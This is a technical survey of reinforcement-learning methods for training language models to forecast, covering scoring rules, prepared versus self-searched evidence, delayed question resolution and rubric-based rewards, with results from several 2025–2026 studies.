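Beta(8,8) did clearly worse, perhaps because it puts little weight on low probabilities. Only about 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so good forecasts are often low, and this reward barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.05 from one of 0.15. But more weight at low probabilities is not always better, since Beta(2,8) has the most and did not perform best.

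The smaller differences could be due to chance. Turtel and colleagues trained the Brier and log score versions three times each but the others only once, and another run with different random choices might rank the versions differently. The versions also did not all use the same amount of computation, since their average answer length ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical score to 2,692 with Beta(8,8).

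The Brier score is a sensible default. The log score may be worth trying when calibration at low probabilities matters most, if developers cap its largest penalties.

### Rewarding answers in free text

On a free-text question, the model has to give an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues use a version of the Brier score that gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

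This score on its own gives the model little reason to try hard questions. If its best guess has a chance c of being right and it honestly reports q = c, its expected score is

c[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − c)c² = c².

Chandak and colleagues found that training on the Brier score alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, where improving a guess from a 5% to a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score by only 0.0075. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, because the stated probability then had no effect on the reward.

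They therefore combined the two by adding a point for a correct answer. The expected reward becomes c + c², and the same improvement raises it by 0.0575, nearly eight times as much as before. The extra point does not depend on q, so for any given answer the best q is still the true chance that it is right.

OpenForecaster-8B was trained with this reward. In an early workshop version of the paper, the 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as GPT-OSS-120b. Training also improved its calibration on tests unrelated to forecasting, which suggests that it got better at judging its own uncertainty in general.

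The method did not transfer as well to an agent that searches for its own evidence. Ye and colleagues used the same questions and reward to train GLM-4.5-Air, then tested it on multiple-choice questions using a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 to 2. The score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo but improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on the FutureX benchmark. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases. The result was probably weak partly because the model had trained on articles chosen for it, and in the test it searched and read less than the untrained version.

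### What outcome rewards have achieved on yes-or-no questions

Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, with news headlines from before a randomly chosen forecast date. They went through the questions in date order, and only once because repeating them led to severe overfitting. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

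ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average, gave the best result with those 10,000 questions. It lowered the Brier score from the untrained model's 0.215 to 0.199, about two-thirds of the total improvement. Adding 100,000 automatically generated questions and combining seven forecasts lowered the score further to 0.190. GRPO without the division reached 0.192 on the larger set and had a slightly lower calibration error than ReMax (0.054 compared with 0.062), which suggests that the choice between these two baselines matters little.

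The final model was less accurate than Polymarket's prices, but it made a profit of $52 in a simulation that bet one share on every test question, compared with $39 for o1. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still make money if it is right often enough when the two disagree. The simulation added one cent to the price of each share to cover trading costs, and real trades might have cost more.

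Mantic gave its model research prepared in advance, along with tools for describing several scenarios for when the event might happen and combining them into a probability. Training with both the research and the tools raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models, according to the post for Thinking Machines. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached 38.6.

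Good evidence may therefore help a model learn, as well as giving it a better starting point. A model without any news has to guess on many questions, and feedback can't supply the recent news it lacks. But Mantic removed the research and the tools together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The trained model also made different mistakes from the other models. The best combination of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

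#### The overlap in Mantic's dates

Mantic's training questions run to December 2025, while its test questions come from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. None of the test questions were in the training set, but the model trained on events that happened after its test forecasts. Suppose a test question asked in April whether two countries would sign a trade deal by June. A training question from October might come with a research summary that mentions the deal. If the model repeats this fact in its reasoning and its forecast scores well, the update makes the model more likely to write that text again.

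The model could also learn patterns specific to 2025, such as how often governments carried out their threats to raise tariffs. That would help it answer questions from the spring of 2025 but not forecast 2027 any better.

The overlap particularly affects the comparison with other companies' models. Mantic included only models whose knowledge cutoff was before the tournament began, but its own model could have learned about later events by training on questions up to December 2025.

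How much this helped is unknown. The version without research gained only 3 points, so remembering outcomes alone probably doesn't explain the full gain of 7 points. But that version had no summaries to learn from, so its result gives little evidence about how much facts picked up from summaries helped. The post shows that training improved forecasts on new questions from the same period, but not that it improved forecasts of later events. A cleaner test would train only on questions that resolved before April 2025, as the Tinker recipe's split by date would require, or evaluate on a tournament from 2026.

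Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison wrote the post with Mantic. Jeen and colleagues also have a paper, *Reaching the frontier of AI forecasting with reinforcement learning*, at the *Forecasting as a New Frontier of Intelligence* workshop at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

### Keeping a training run stable

Some rollouts end without a usable probability but still need a reward. Turtel and colleagues' 2025 study scores them 1 in training, the worst possible Brier score, and 0.25 in testing, the same as a forecast of 0.5. Using 0.25 in training could teach the model not to answer. If an event happens and most rollouts gave it a 10% chance, those rollouts score 0.81, and a rollout without an answer would be reinforced for scoring much better.

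Penalties for invalid answers usually work quickly. In the Tinker recipe, where an invalid answer earns the lowest possible reward, the share of valid answers from GLM-5.3 rose from 98.6% to nearly 100% within 16 steps. Ye and colleagues also deduct points for smaller faults, such as probabilities that don't add up to about 1. They prove that these penalties don't change the best possible forecasts, as long as the model can make those forecasts in the right format.

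The Brier reward depends only on the final probability, so it does not penalize unreadable reasoning. Without safeguards, the 2025 model trained without the division sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote fragments. The model trained with the division wrote more readable text, but it put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90% (compared with 7.9% for the other model) and gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, unexpected foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced but did not eliminate these problems.

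The log score can also cause instability. Suppose four rollouts forecast 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.001, and the event happens. Their log scores are −1.2, −1.6, −2.3 and −6.9, which average −3.0. The forecast of 0.1 scores above this average, so the update reinforces it, even though it gave a low probability to an event that happened. Under the Brier score, the same forecast scores below average, so the update makes it less likely. The log score still favors the right probability over many questions, but rare extreme forecasts make its updates more erratic.

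Mantic found training with the Brier score more stable and suggests this as the reason. Turtel and colleagues got good results with the log score, but only with the limit on extreme forecasts described earlier. Ye and colleagues show that a score that only limits the penalty for a very low probability is no longer strictly proper. If an event has a true probability of 0.0005, a forecast of zero then scores slightly better on average than a forecast of 0.0005, and forecasting zero can be a serious mistake outside training.

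The software can also bias the updates. Developers often use one program to generate rollouts quickly and another to calculate the updates. Even with identical weights, small differences in arithmetic can make the two programs calculate different probabilities for the same token. If these differed by 0.1% in the same direction on every token, the probabilities of a 1,000-token rollout would differ by a factor of about 2.7. In practice many of the differences cancel out, but the update is still partly based on text that was more or less likely to be generated than the second program calculates.

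Mantic corrects for this with importance sampling, which adjusts each advantage using the ratio of the two programs' probabilities. Text that was more common in the rollouts than the training program would predict counts for less. Mantic also found that larger batches tended to make training unstable, and settled on 64 questions per update.

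## Training the model to do its own research

A model trained on prepared evidence learns to make better use of a fixed text, but training can't give it facts that the text lacks. If the search agents missed an important court filing, every rollout on that question lacks it too, and the model learns to make the best forecast it can without it. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Your Own Research* that Mantic's researchers acknowledged this limit in their ICML paper and proposed moving the search into training.

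*we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a blog post by a researcher whose Oxford thesis was on the same subject, reports that when models worked from prepared summaries, stronger models and more training improved the forecasts only up to a plateau. The level of the plateau depended on the length of the summaries. Once the model could search during training, its scores kept improving. The researcher also changed the tools and the training questions along the way, so search may not account for all of the improvement.

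### The information gap and the reporting gap

Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap, which comes from failing to find evidence that was available on the forecast date, and a reporting gap, which comes from turning the evidence it did find into the wrong probability.

Suppose a question asks whether a merger will close by June. A regulator's notice in the news archive shows either that the review is nearly finished, which makes the chance 0.9, or that the regulator has extended it, which makes the chance 0.3. The two cases are equally common. A forecaster who hasn't found the notice can do no better than 0.6, but this one is overconfident and says 0.8. Its expected Brier score is 0.28, which has three parts:

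- 0.15 is the score of a perfect forecaster who has read the notice, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7.
- 0.09 is the information gap, because 0.6 is 0.3 away from the right answer in both cases, and 0.3² = 0.09.
- 0.04 is the reporting gap, (0.8 − 0.6)².

Training on prepared evidence can remove only the last 0.04. If the model runs its own searches, the same reward can also reduce the 0.09, because rollouts that find the notice tend to score better, and the update reinforces the queries that led to it.

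Ye and colleagues prove that the error divides this way under any strictly proper score, as long as no later information leaks in. The proof doesn't establish which gap training will reduce, since the reward depends only on their sum. Researchers also can't measure the two gaps directly, because nobody knows the ideal probabilities for real events.

### How AlphaBet trains the search

Ye and colleagues' method, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air to research questions in a dated news archive. On each forecast date, the model can make up to 200 tool calls to search for articles, read them in full and run short programs. It then gives a probability for every possible outcome. The model makes sixteen attempts, or rollouts, at the same question on the same date. The training update applies each rollout's advantage to everything the model wrote, including its search queries, but not to the articles the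 tools returned.

The training set has 1,028 Polymarket events. The model forecasts each one on about four dates on average, which makes 3,965 event-date pairs. All the forecast dates fall after the release of GLM-4.5-Air in July 2025, so the model's original training data cannot contain the outcomes. The main test uses 797 event-date pairs from 230 later events, which closed between March and May 2026.

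Most of these events have more than two possible outcomes, so the scores use the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2. Assigning equal probability to K outcomes gives a score of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two outcomes and 0.9 for ten. This uniform guess averages 0.771 on the main test. The table also shows scores on FutureX, a benchmark from which Ye and colleagues took 343 questions.

| Forecaster | Main test | FutureX |
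|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Untrained, with the BLF procedure | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, carrying notes forward | 0.630 | 0.545 |
| Trained on several dates, without notes | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The untrained model beat the uniform guess by only 0.040, and the best version of AlphaBet beat it by 0.145. The share of forecasts in which the model's top choice was correct rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. The trained model was still well behind the market, giving the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd forecast did, on a geometric average, up from about half before training.

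A team could get part of this improvement without training. BLF, a procedure by Kevin Murphy, has a model keep a record of its current probability, evidence and open questions while it searches. With BLF, the untrained GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.671, achieving more than half of the improvement from training. The comparison somewhat favors BLF, because its score is for the average of four forecasts, while AlphaBet's is the average score of single forecasts.

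### Better evidence or better judgment?

To find out which gap had narrowed, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model collected before and after training. They removed its queries, reasoning and forecasts, and gave the articles to several models that had no search tools. Each of these models forecast the same questions with the untrained model's articles, with the trained model's articles, and with no articles.

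| Reader | No articles | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every reader scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles, and these differences are statistically significant. Two of the readers came from other companies, so the articles must be more useful in general, not just better suited to the model that found them. Replacing the untrained GLM reader with the trained one, while keeping the articles the same, improved the score by 0.058 to 0.060, so better judgment helped about four times as much as better evidence.

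Part of the reason is that the untrained model could already search fairly well. The articles it found improved the readers' scores by 0.10 to 0.12 over having none, and training the search added only about a tenth of that. The untrained model was much worse at using what it found. Without any articles, it scored 0.801, which is worse than the uniform guess. The trained reader did 0.035 better even with no articles, so more than half of its advantage probably came from giving more sensible probabilities in general. The rest came from reading the evidence better.

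The experiment doesn't explain all of AlphaBet's improvement. Replacing the untrained reader and its articles with the trained reader and its articles improves the score by 0.074, but the full agents differ by 0.105. One likely cause is that unusable answers are scored differently. In the main test they get the worst possible score, 2, while in the reader experiment they count as a uniform guess. If the untrained agent often failed to give a usable answer, some of the improvement came from learning to finish the task.

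These results suggest that prepared evidence could have produced much of the gain, but Ye and colleagues did not train a version that only read the untrained model's articles. In their closest comparison, a version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on prepared articles with the OpenForecaster method did worse on the main test. When searching for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. It was also trained on free-text questions, so the difference in search may not be the only reason for its weak result.

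### Several forecast dates for each event

An event that stays open for six weeks can provide a training question in the first week, the third and the last. All three have the same outcome, but the best forecast may rise from 0.3 at first to 0.8 near the end as more evidence appears. The score still works for each date because, over many events, a forecast scores best when it matches how often events turn out that way given the evidence available at the time. AlphaBet also compares each rollout only with others from the same date. Otherwise, the update would reward later forecasts just because the question is easier by then.

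To measure the benefit, Ye and colleagues trained another version on the same 1,028 events with one date each. They chose early, middle and late dates in equal numbers and kept the amount of training the same. Using several dates improved the Brier score on the main test from 0.668 to 0.626, and the benefit was largest far from resolution:

| Time before the event closed | Improvement from training on several dates |
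|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

This is probably because early forecasts have more room for improvement. In the last few days before a question resolves, the news often makes the outcome fairly clear, and a model can do well by finding and reading one article. Weeks earlier, it has to weigh incomplete evidence and judge how much could still change, which takes more practice.

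Repetition could also explain part of the difference. The single-date version trained on each task about four times as often, because it had the same amount of training but about a quarter as many tasks. Turtel and colleagues found in 2025 that repeating questions led to severe overfitting, so the single-date version may have partly memorized its training set. Training a version on 3,965 different events, with one date each, would show whether forecasting the same event on several dates helps in itself. That version might well do better than AlphaBet, because four forecasts on one event still depend on a single outcome. But good questions are scarce, and adding dates to existing questions doesn't require writing new ones.

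#### Why carrying notes forward did not help

Human forecasters usually remember their earlier reasoning when they return to a question. Ye and colleagues gave one version of AlphaBet a notebook so that it could do the same. After each forecast, the model wrote down its current view, the supporting evidence and what it still needed to find out, and it received these notes on the next date. This version scored 0.630 on the main test, no better than the 0.626 of the version without notes, and each training step took about 2.3 times as long.

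Ye and colleagues suggest that the rewards caused the problem. Suppose the model notes in January that a court will rule on March 3, and this helps it make a good forecast in late February. The February reward reinforces only what the model wrote in February. The January note's reward depends on the January forecast, which the model made before writing the note, so the note could not have improved it. Training therefore never directly teaches the model to write useful notes. Adding some of the later reward to the earlier update could fix this, but they have not yet tried it.

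Notes may also add little in this setting, because the earlier articles remain in the archive and a model that starts over can find them again.

### A small agent that beats larger ones but not a constant 0.5

Afifi and colleagues trained a smaller agent, based on Qwen3.5-35B, on yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. They used 2,113 questions for training and 265 later ones for testing. Each question had a market price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which was 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. The agent could run up to three web searches and read web pages, old versions of Wikipedia articles and financial data, but it could not look up the market price. The reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the agent failed to submit a forecast. A forecast of 0.5 always earns 0.75, so the agent had a reason to submit one.

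After a single pass through the training questions, the agent submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79%, and its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Attempted searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. Afifi and colleagues interpret this as growing discipline, but the untrained agent averaged more attempts than the three allowed. At least half of the drop could be the agent learning to stop when it had no searches left.

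Afifi and colleagues emphasize that the trained agent had a better Brier score than four leading models using the same tools. It scored 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and beat the other three by 0.019 to 0.032. But answering 0.5 to every question, with no research, would have scored 0.250, better than all five. The lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is also too small to mean much. If the two models' scores differed by 0.1 on a typical question, the standard error of the average difference over 265 questions would be about 0.006, three times the lead.

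The questions could be forecast, as the market price scored 0.189. When Afifi and colleagues let the agents look up the price, their forecasts all moved toward it and scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Losing access to the price worsened the leading models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the Qwen agents' scores by about 0.04, several times the effect of training. Forecasting agents should therefore be compared only when all of them have the price or none do.

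Poor evidence probably explains much of the gap between the agents and the market. One question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026, with a forecast date of June 11. Two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing, and the leak filter rejected the Wikipedia page on the negotiations because it contained a later date. Claude's forecast was 0.35, while the market was at 0.11. The meeting did not happen. In another run, the trained Qwen agent first searched for Trump's Iran policy and the nuclear deal, then for his positions in the 2024 campaign. Its last search found an April 2026 article about current negotiations, and its estimate rose from 0.08 to 0.75. It then read the article, concluded that the talks were going through intermediaries, and submitted 0.20.

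On the 104 questions with a market price between 30% and 70%, the trained agent's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 grew to 0.007. Afifi and colleagues conclude that training helps most when the crowd is undecided. But both models scored worse on these questions (0.274 and 0.281) than a constant forecast of 0.5 would have, so the trained agent may have led only because its forecasts were less extreme.

Another experiment suggests that the agent could become better calibrated without learning to search. With search switched off, training lowered the calibration error from 0.170 to 0.103, a larger reduction than with search on, in both absolute and relative terms. The study shows that a small amount of training can make a small agent finish its forecasts and be less overconfident. The trained agent's forecasts were about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5's under these conditions and cost about 1 cent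 each instead of 24. The study gives little evidence that the agent learned to find better information.

### Mantic's larger agent

Mantic has since trained one model to do both the research and the forecasting. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes the agent, which is based on a model called Inkling 2 Small. The agent answers numerical questions with a full probability distribution, which Mantic evaluates with the log score.

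Mantic first looked for training questions on Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi, where about 848,000 numerical questions had resolved in 2026. Removing duplicates left 304,000. Most of those were about sports, weather or cryptocurrency prices, and after a final quality check only about 3,900 remained. Mantic therefore generated 45,000 questions from news. One asked how many vessels Japan's Foreign Ministry would report as remaining in the Persian Gulf by June 30, 2026. As the model trained on the generated questions, its scores also improved on questions from the public platforms.

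Thousands of rollouts search at the same time during training, which is more than ordinary data services can handle. At the services' rate limits, the run would have taken about nine years, so Mantic copied the data into its own databases. These include 1.32 terabytes of Wikipedia's revision history, which lets the agent search Wikipedia as it was on any past date.

Mantic also changed the reward to reduce noise. In one of its simulations, an overconfident forecast beat a calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast scored much better on average. Mantic therefore combines the score on the actual outcome with the expected score under a reference forecast from a group of leading models that research the same question.

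The reference makes the reward steadier but changes the forecast that earns the most. Take a yes-or-no event with a true probability q and a reference forecast r. If the outcome has weight λ and the reference has weight 1 − λ, the forecast with the highest expected reward is

λq + (1 − λ)r.

If the weights are equal, the true probability is 0.8 and the reference is 0.6, the best answer is 0.7. The agent therefore learns partly from events and partly by imitating stronger models, including their mistakes.

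Mantic tested the agent on 200 numerical questions with forecast dates after September 15, 2026, the knowledge cutoff of Inkling 2 Small. The agent was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and cost one-fifteenth as much per forecast. This result is stronger than Afifi and colleagues' because the agent matched one of the best current models, although 200 questions are too few to detect a small difference in accuracy. The reference forecasts probably helped the agent reach that accuracy, so the result does not show how much it could have learned from outcomes alone.

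The training question about the Persian Gulf resolved in June, before the model's knowledge cutoff in September. If many other training questions did too, the agent could have earned some of its rewards by remembering answers. That would have made training less effective, but it could not have inflated the score on the later test questions.

### When training the search is worth the cost

Preparing evidence in advance takes one round of research per question, however many rollouts the model makes. When the model searches during training, each rollout needs its own round. Afifi and colleagues ran eight rollouts per question, so their 2,113 questions needed 16,896 rounds of research. AlphaBet's main run used 136 H200 GPUs for about 62 hours, or roughly 8,400 GPU-hours. Eight of those GPUs ran only the search system.

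Long searches are expensive because the model reprocesses all the earlier text at every step. According to *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, training cost rose with the square of the rollout's length, so ten tool calls would cost about 11 times as much as three. A model trained with as few as three calls could still make good use of ten in testing, so useful training was possible for a few thousand dollars.

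For a first project, preparing the evidence once is the better choice. AlphaBet's results suggest that most of the early gain comes from better judgment, and fixed evidence is also easier to check for leaks. Before training the model to search, a team can estimate how much better searching would add by having a stronger agent research a few hundred of the same questions, giving the trained forecaster each set of articles separately, and comparing the scores. If the stronger agent's articles hardly help, training the search is unlikely to help much either. If they help a lot, the team should check before training that its tools and leak filter let the model reach the evidence, because training can't make up for searches that return nothing.

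Training the search makes the most sense for a model that will do its own research in use and make a very large number of forecasts. If training costs $5,000 and saves 23 cents per forecast, the difference in cost between Claude Opus 4.5 and the small agent in the study by Afifi and colleagues, it would pay for itself after about 22,000 forecasts. Most forecasting teams need far fewer, but Mantic made 100,000 forecasts about companies in the S&P 500 for a single demonstration.

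## Learning when the answers arrive late

An agent forecasting a live question can search the whole web without an archive or a filter, because no page contains the outcome yet. The drawback is the resolution lag, the time between a forecast and a usable answer, which may be a day for a temperature or several years for an election.

When a question takes a long time to resolve, the model changes before the reward arrives. Suppose a developer updates a model every day and asks it a question that resolves in 90 days. By then, the model has been updated 90 times and may reason quite differently from the version that made the forecast. Importance sampling, which Mantic uses to correct small differences between two programs, can adjust for this in principle. But if the updates have raised the probability of every token in a 1,000-token rollout by 1%, importance sampling weights that rollout by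 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so it dominates the update. Developers can cap these weights to keep the update stable, but this removes part of the correction.

### FutureWorld's daily cycle

*FutureWorld* keeps the lag to one day. Its system repeats the same steps every evening:

1. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, mostly with templates. One asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas on April 18 would be between 84 and 85°F.
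2. A language model removes questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to check. From the roughly 2,000 that remain, the system picks 500, balancing the subjects and avoiding near-duplicates.
3. At 20:00, the model in training makes four rollouts on each question, with at least one Google search in each. The system stores the searches, the results, the reasoning and the final probability.
4. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers on the original websites.
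5. It adds a reward to each stored rollout, which is the Brier score with a minus sign, or −1 if the rollout has no valid probability.
6. It updates the model with GRPO and saves the new version.

On this schedule, the model starts each new batch half an hour before it learns from the previous one. Its rollouts are therefore only about one update old when the system trains on them, which is unlikely to cause trouble.

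For eight days, the researchers trained three small models this way: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They then tested every saved version of each model on the same new questions, all due to resolve the next day. For all three models, accuracy generally rose with each day of training, while the Brier score and the calibration error fell. In a separate four-day run, Qwen2.5-3B generally improved more when it received more questions per day.

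These results show that the delayed loop works, but they are weaker evidence that the models' judgment improved. The final test covers a single day, and scores vary a lot from day to day. When the researchers tested six much larger agents on four consecutive days, all six did far worse on the third. The small models also had simpler things to learn than forecasting. On a separate set of questions, the untrained Qwen2.5-3B scored zero because it rarely gave its answer in the required format. Temperatures usually fall outside a range as narrow as the one in the Dallas question, so a model could also improve on all three measures by learning to give low probabilities.

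Another possible shortcut is copying the odds. *FutureWorld* did not block prediction-market or betting sites, and Afifi and colleagues found that access to the market price improved small agents' Brier scores by about 0.04. Some of the improvement in *FutureWorld* could therefore come from agents learning to look up the price.

Over five days, the system also could not find an answer to 35.65% of the questions on the scheduled evening, because websites published late or organizers postponed or canceled events. It discarded these questions, along with about 700 finished rollouts a day. Waiting one more evening would have reduced the missing share to 20%.

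Discarding unanswered questions does more harm if the missing answers differ from the known ones. Suppose 178 of 500 questions have no answer and 30% of the other 322 resolve yes. The true share of yes answers among all 500 could be from 19% to 55%. If many of the discarded questions are about postponed events, the remaining questions make events look more likely to happen on schedule than they are.

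### Saving the evidence for later training

For longer lags, a developer can store the evidence and let the current model write new forecasts once the answer is known. Chen and colleagues do this in *Evolving with Open Worlds*. One group of agents searches while a question is open, and another forecasts from the saved results. After the event, the forecasting model can practice on the saved evidence as often as training requires, without searching a web that now contains the answer. Training uses these new rollouts, so it doesn't need the old model's text.

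The researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.7-Flash on successful forecasts in two rounds, as the collection of resolved questions grew from 600 to 1,000. The Brier score on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.651 to 0.636 after the first round and 0.630 after the second. The improvement is small, and because the second round also used more questions, it isn't clear that repeating the cycle itself helped. These updates don't train the search agents, so using saved evidence has the same limitation as the prepared evidence in the previous section.

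Their questions also resolve the next day. The method doesn't require this, but a longer lag creates a problem that didn't arise for either system.

### Why early answers mislead

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 questions about whether something will happen within 30 days, and 300 of the events happen, spread evenly over the month. A question can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. On day 10 the developer has 100 answers, all yes. A model trained on them would learn to forecast 1, when the right average is 0.3. Even on day 29, all 290 answers would be yes. Someone watching the answers come in might mistake this pattern for a real change in how often such events happen.

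The simplest remedy is to leave all 1,000 questions out of training until the deadline has passed. If the questions have different deadlines, the developer can add each one to the training set on its own deadline, even if the event happened weeks earlier. The training set then contains every question that has come due, whatever its outcome. At first it contains only questions with short deadlines, so training on the longer ones starts later.

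Adding questions at a steady rate hides the bias without removing its cause. If the developer adds 1,000 of these questions every day, then after the first month each day brings 300 yes answers from the open cohorts and the one that has just closed, and 700 no answers from the one that has just closed, which is the right mix. But if the number of new questions grows by 5% a day, the open cohorts, which can only produce yes answers, are larger than the one that is closing, and about 49% of the answers are yes.

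Weighting can help when some answers are still missing after the deadline. Suppose 300 questions resolve yes and 700 resolve no, and the developer finds the answers to 90% of the first group but only half of the second. That gives 270 yes answers and 350 no answers, so 44% of the known answers are yes, compared with 30% of all the questions. Giving each yes a weight of 1/0.9 and each no a weight of 1/0.5 restores the true totals. The developer has to estimate the two rates, for instance by researching a random sample of the missing answers by hand. Weighting can't correct the training set on day 10, because it has no negative answers to weight.

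The developer can also use results from the first ten days without bias if the model gave a ten-day probability at the start as well as a 30-day one. By day 10, the event has happened for 100 of the 1,000 questions and not for the other 900, so every ten-day forecast has an answer and the model can train on all of them immediately.

An early answer can also be wrong. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that adjusts an existing forecast using its past errors. The forecasts were of electricity demand in seven European zones, where operators publish a provisional figure quickly and a settled one months later. Judged against the settled figures, the method improved forecasts in only four zones when it learned from provisional figures, but in all seven when it learned from settled ones, even with a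 simulated delay of 30 days. These are statistical forecasts, but the same risk applies to questions about economic growth or casualties, where the first published number often changes.

### Substitutes for waiting

Developers can reward a model before a question resolves by grading its reasoning, comparing its forecast with its own later forecasts or with market prices, or checking its forecasts for logical consistency. However, a model can do well on each of these measures without forecasting well.

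#### Grading the reasoning

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric that never refers to the outcome. A judge model, GLM-5.2, grades the agent's searches, its handling of evidence, its inferences, the basis for its probabilities and the accuracy of its notes. Each of these five areas has three criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points. The reward is the average score, scaled to between 0 and 1, or −1 if the agent made up a fact or committed another serious error.

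The agent periodically replaces its search history with a summary of its evidence and current forecast, and the judge grades each stretch of work between summaries. The researchers first had Qwen3.6-35B imitate examples of this procedure, then trained it on the rubric with either GRPO or PPO. PPO is the older method and usually trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. They also tried rubric training on an agent without summaries.

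| Version | ForecastBench, 229 questions | Polymarket, 126 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Plain agent, rubric with PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Plain agent, rubric with GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| With summaries, untrained | – | 0.193 |
| With summaries, after imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| With summaries, rubric with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| With summaries, rubric with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
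| Market price | – | 0.134 |

The best version beat every larger model in the comparison on both sets of questions, but it did not beat the market. On the Polymarket questions, most of its improvement came before rubric training. Summaries and imitation lowered the Brier score by 0.059, and rubric training lowered it by a further 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO. Rubric training helped more on ForecastBench. But its benefit seems to depend heavily on the setup, because PPO, the better method with summaries, made the plain agent worse on Polymarket. None of these versions was trained on outcomes, so the results don't show whether rubric training is better than waiting for questions to resolve and training on the outcomes.

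Chai and colleagues partly justify the rubric with a check of 150 forecasting attempts on 30 live questions. Attempts with flawed reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without detected flaws. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But if the flaws the rubric penalizes don't make forecasts less accurate, removing them may not help. Thirty questions are too few to settle either point.

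The rubric also isn't a proper scoring rule. An agent can give a defensible explanation for 0.6 or for 0.8, and the judge can't determine which is closer without the outcome. A model could therefore earn a high grade by citing good sources, discussing several scenarios and changing its forecast in small steps, even if its probabilities are poor. Chai and colleagues prove that grading each stretch of work gives the right updates on average, with less noise, if the grades match the expected final reward. It is uncertain whether a language model's grades come close to matching it.

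UniPat AI's Echo also trains on rubric scores from live forecasts. The news site ohsem.me reports that the company uses a system called Automated Rubric Search to find useful patterns of reasoning. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, the resulting model, EchoZ-1.0, outperformed leading language models and human traders on a prediction leaderboard. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the rubric contributed.

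#### Comparing earlier and later forecasts

An agent that returns to an open question may notice what it missed the first time. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called Milkyway that keeps a record of each forecast and its evidence. After the second visit, an editing step compares the records and writes guidance for the next visit, such as which source to check or when to remain uncertain. The model's weights don't change.

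The researchers had agents forecast the same *FutureWorld* questions on each of the last four days before resolution. The table shows how much the scores rose from the first day to the last, in points out of 100.

| Model and resolution date | Questions | Nothing carried over | Free-form notes | Milkyway's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, May 5 | 35 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, May 6 | 28 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 16.9 |
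| Qwen3.5, May 6 | 28 | 3.7 | – | 13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, May 6 | 28 | 4.5 | – | 15.5 |

Milkyway's guidance added 9 to 13 points beyond what the agents gained from newer information alone. The gains are consistent, but three of the rows appear to use the same 28 questions, so the whole comparison probably uses only 63 distinct questions.

The main example is also weaker evidence for Milkyway's guidance than it seems, because most of the correction happened without it. The agents had to forecast a measure of migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the answer was 4.48. Milkyway first forecast 35.20, then 5.46 on the second visit, before it had any guidance to read. Its later forecasts were 5.23 and 5.24, while the agents without the guidance ended near 27 because they were using the wrong statistic. The guidance may have kept Milkyway on the right statistic after the second visit.

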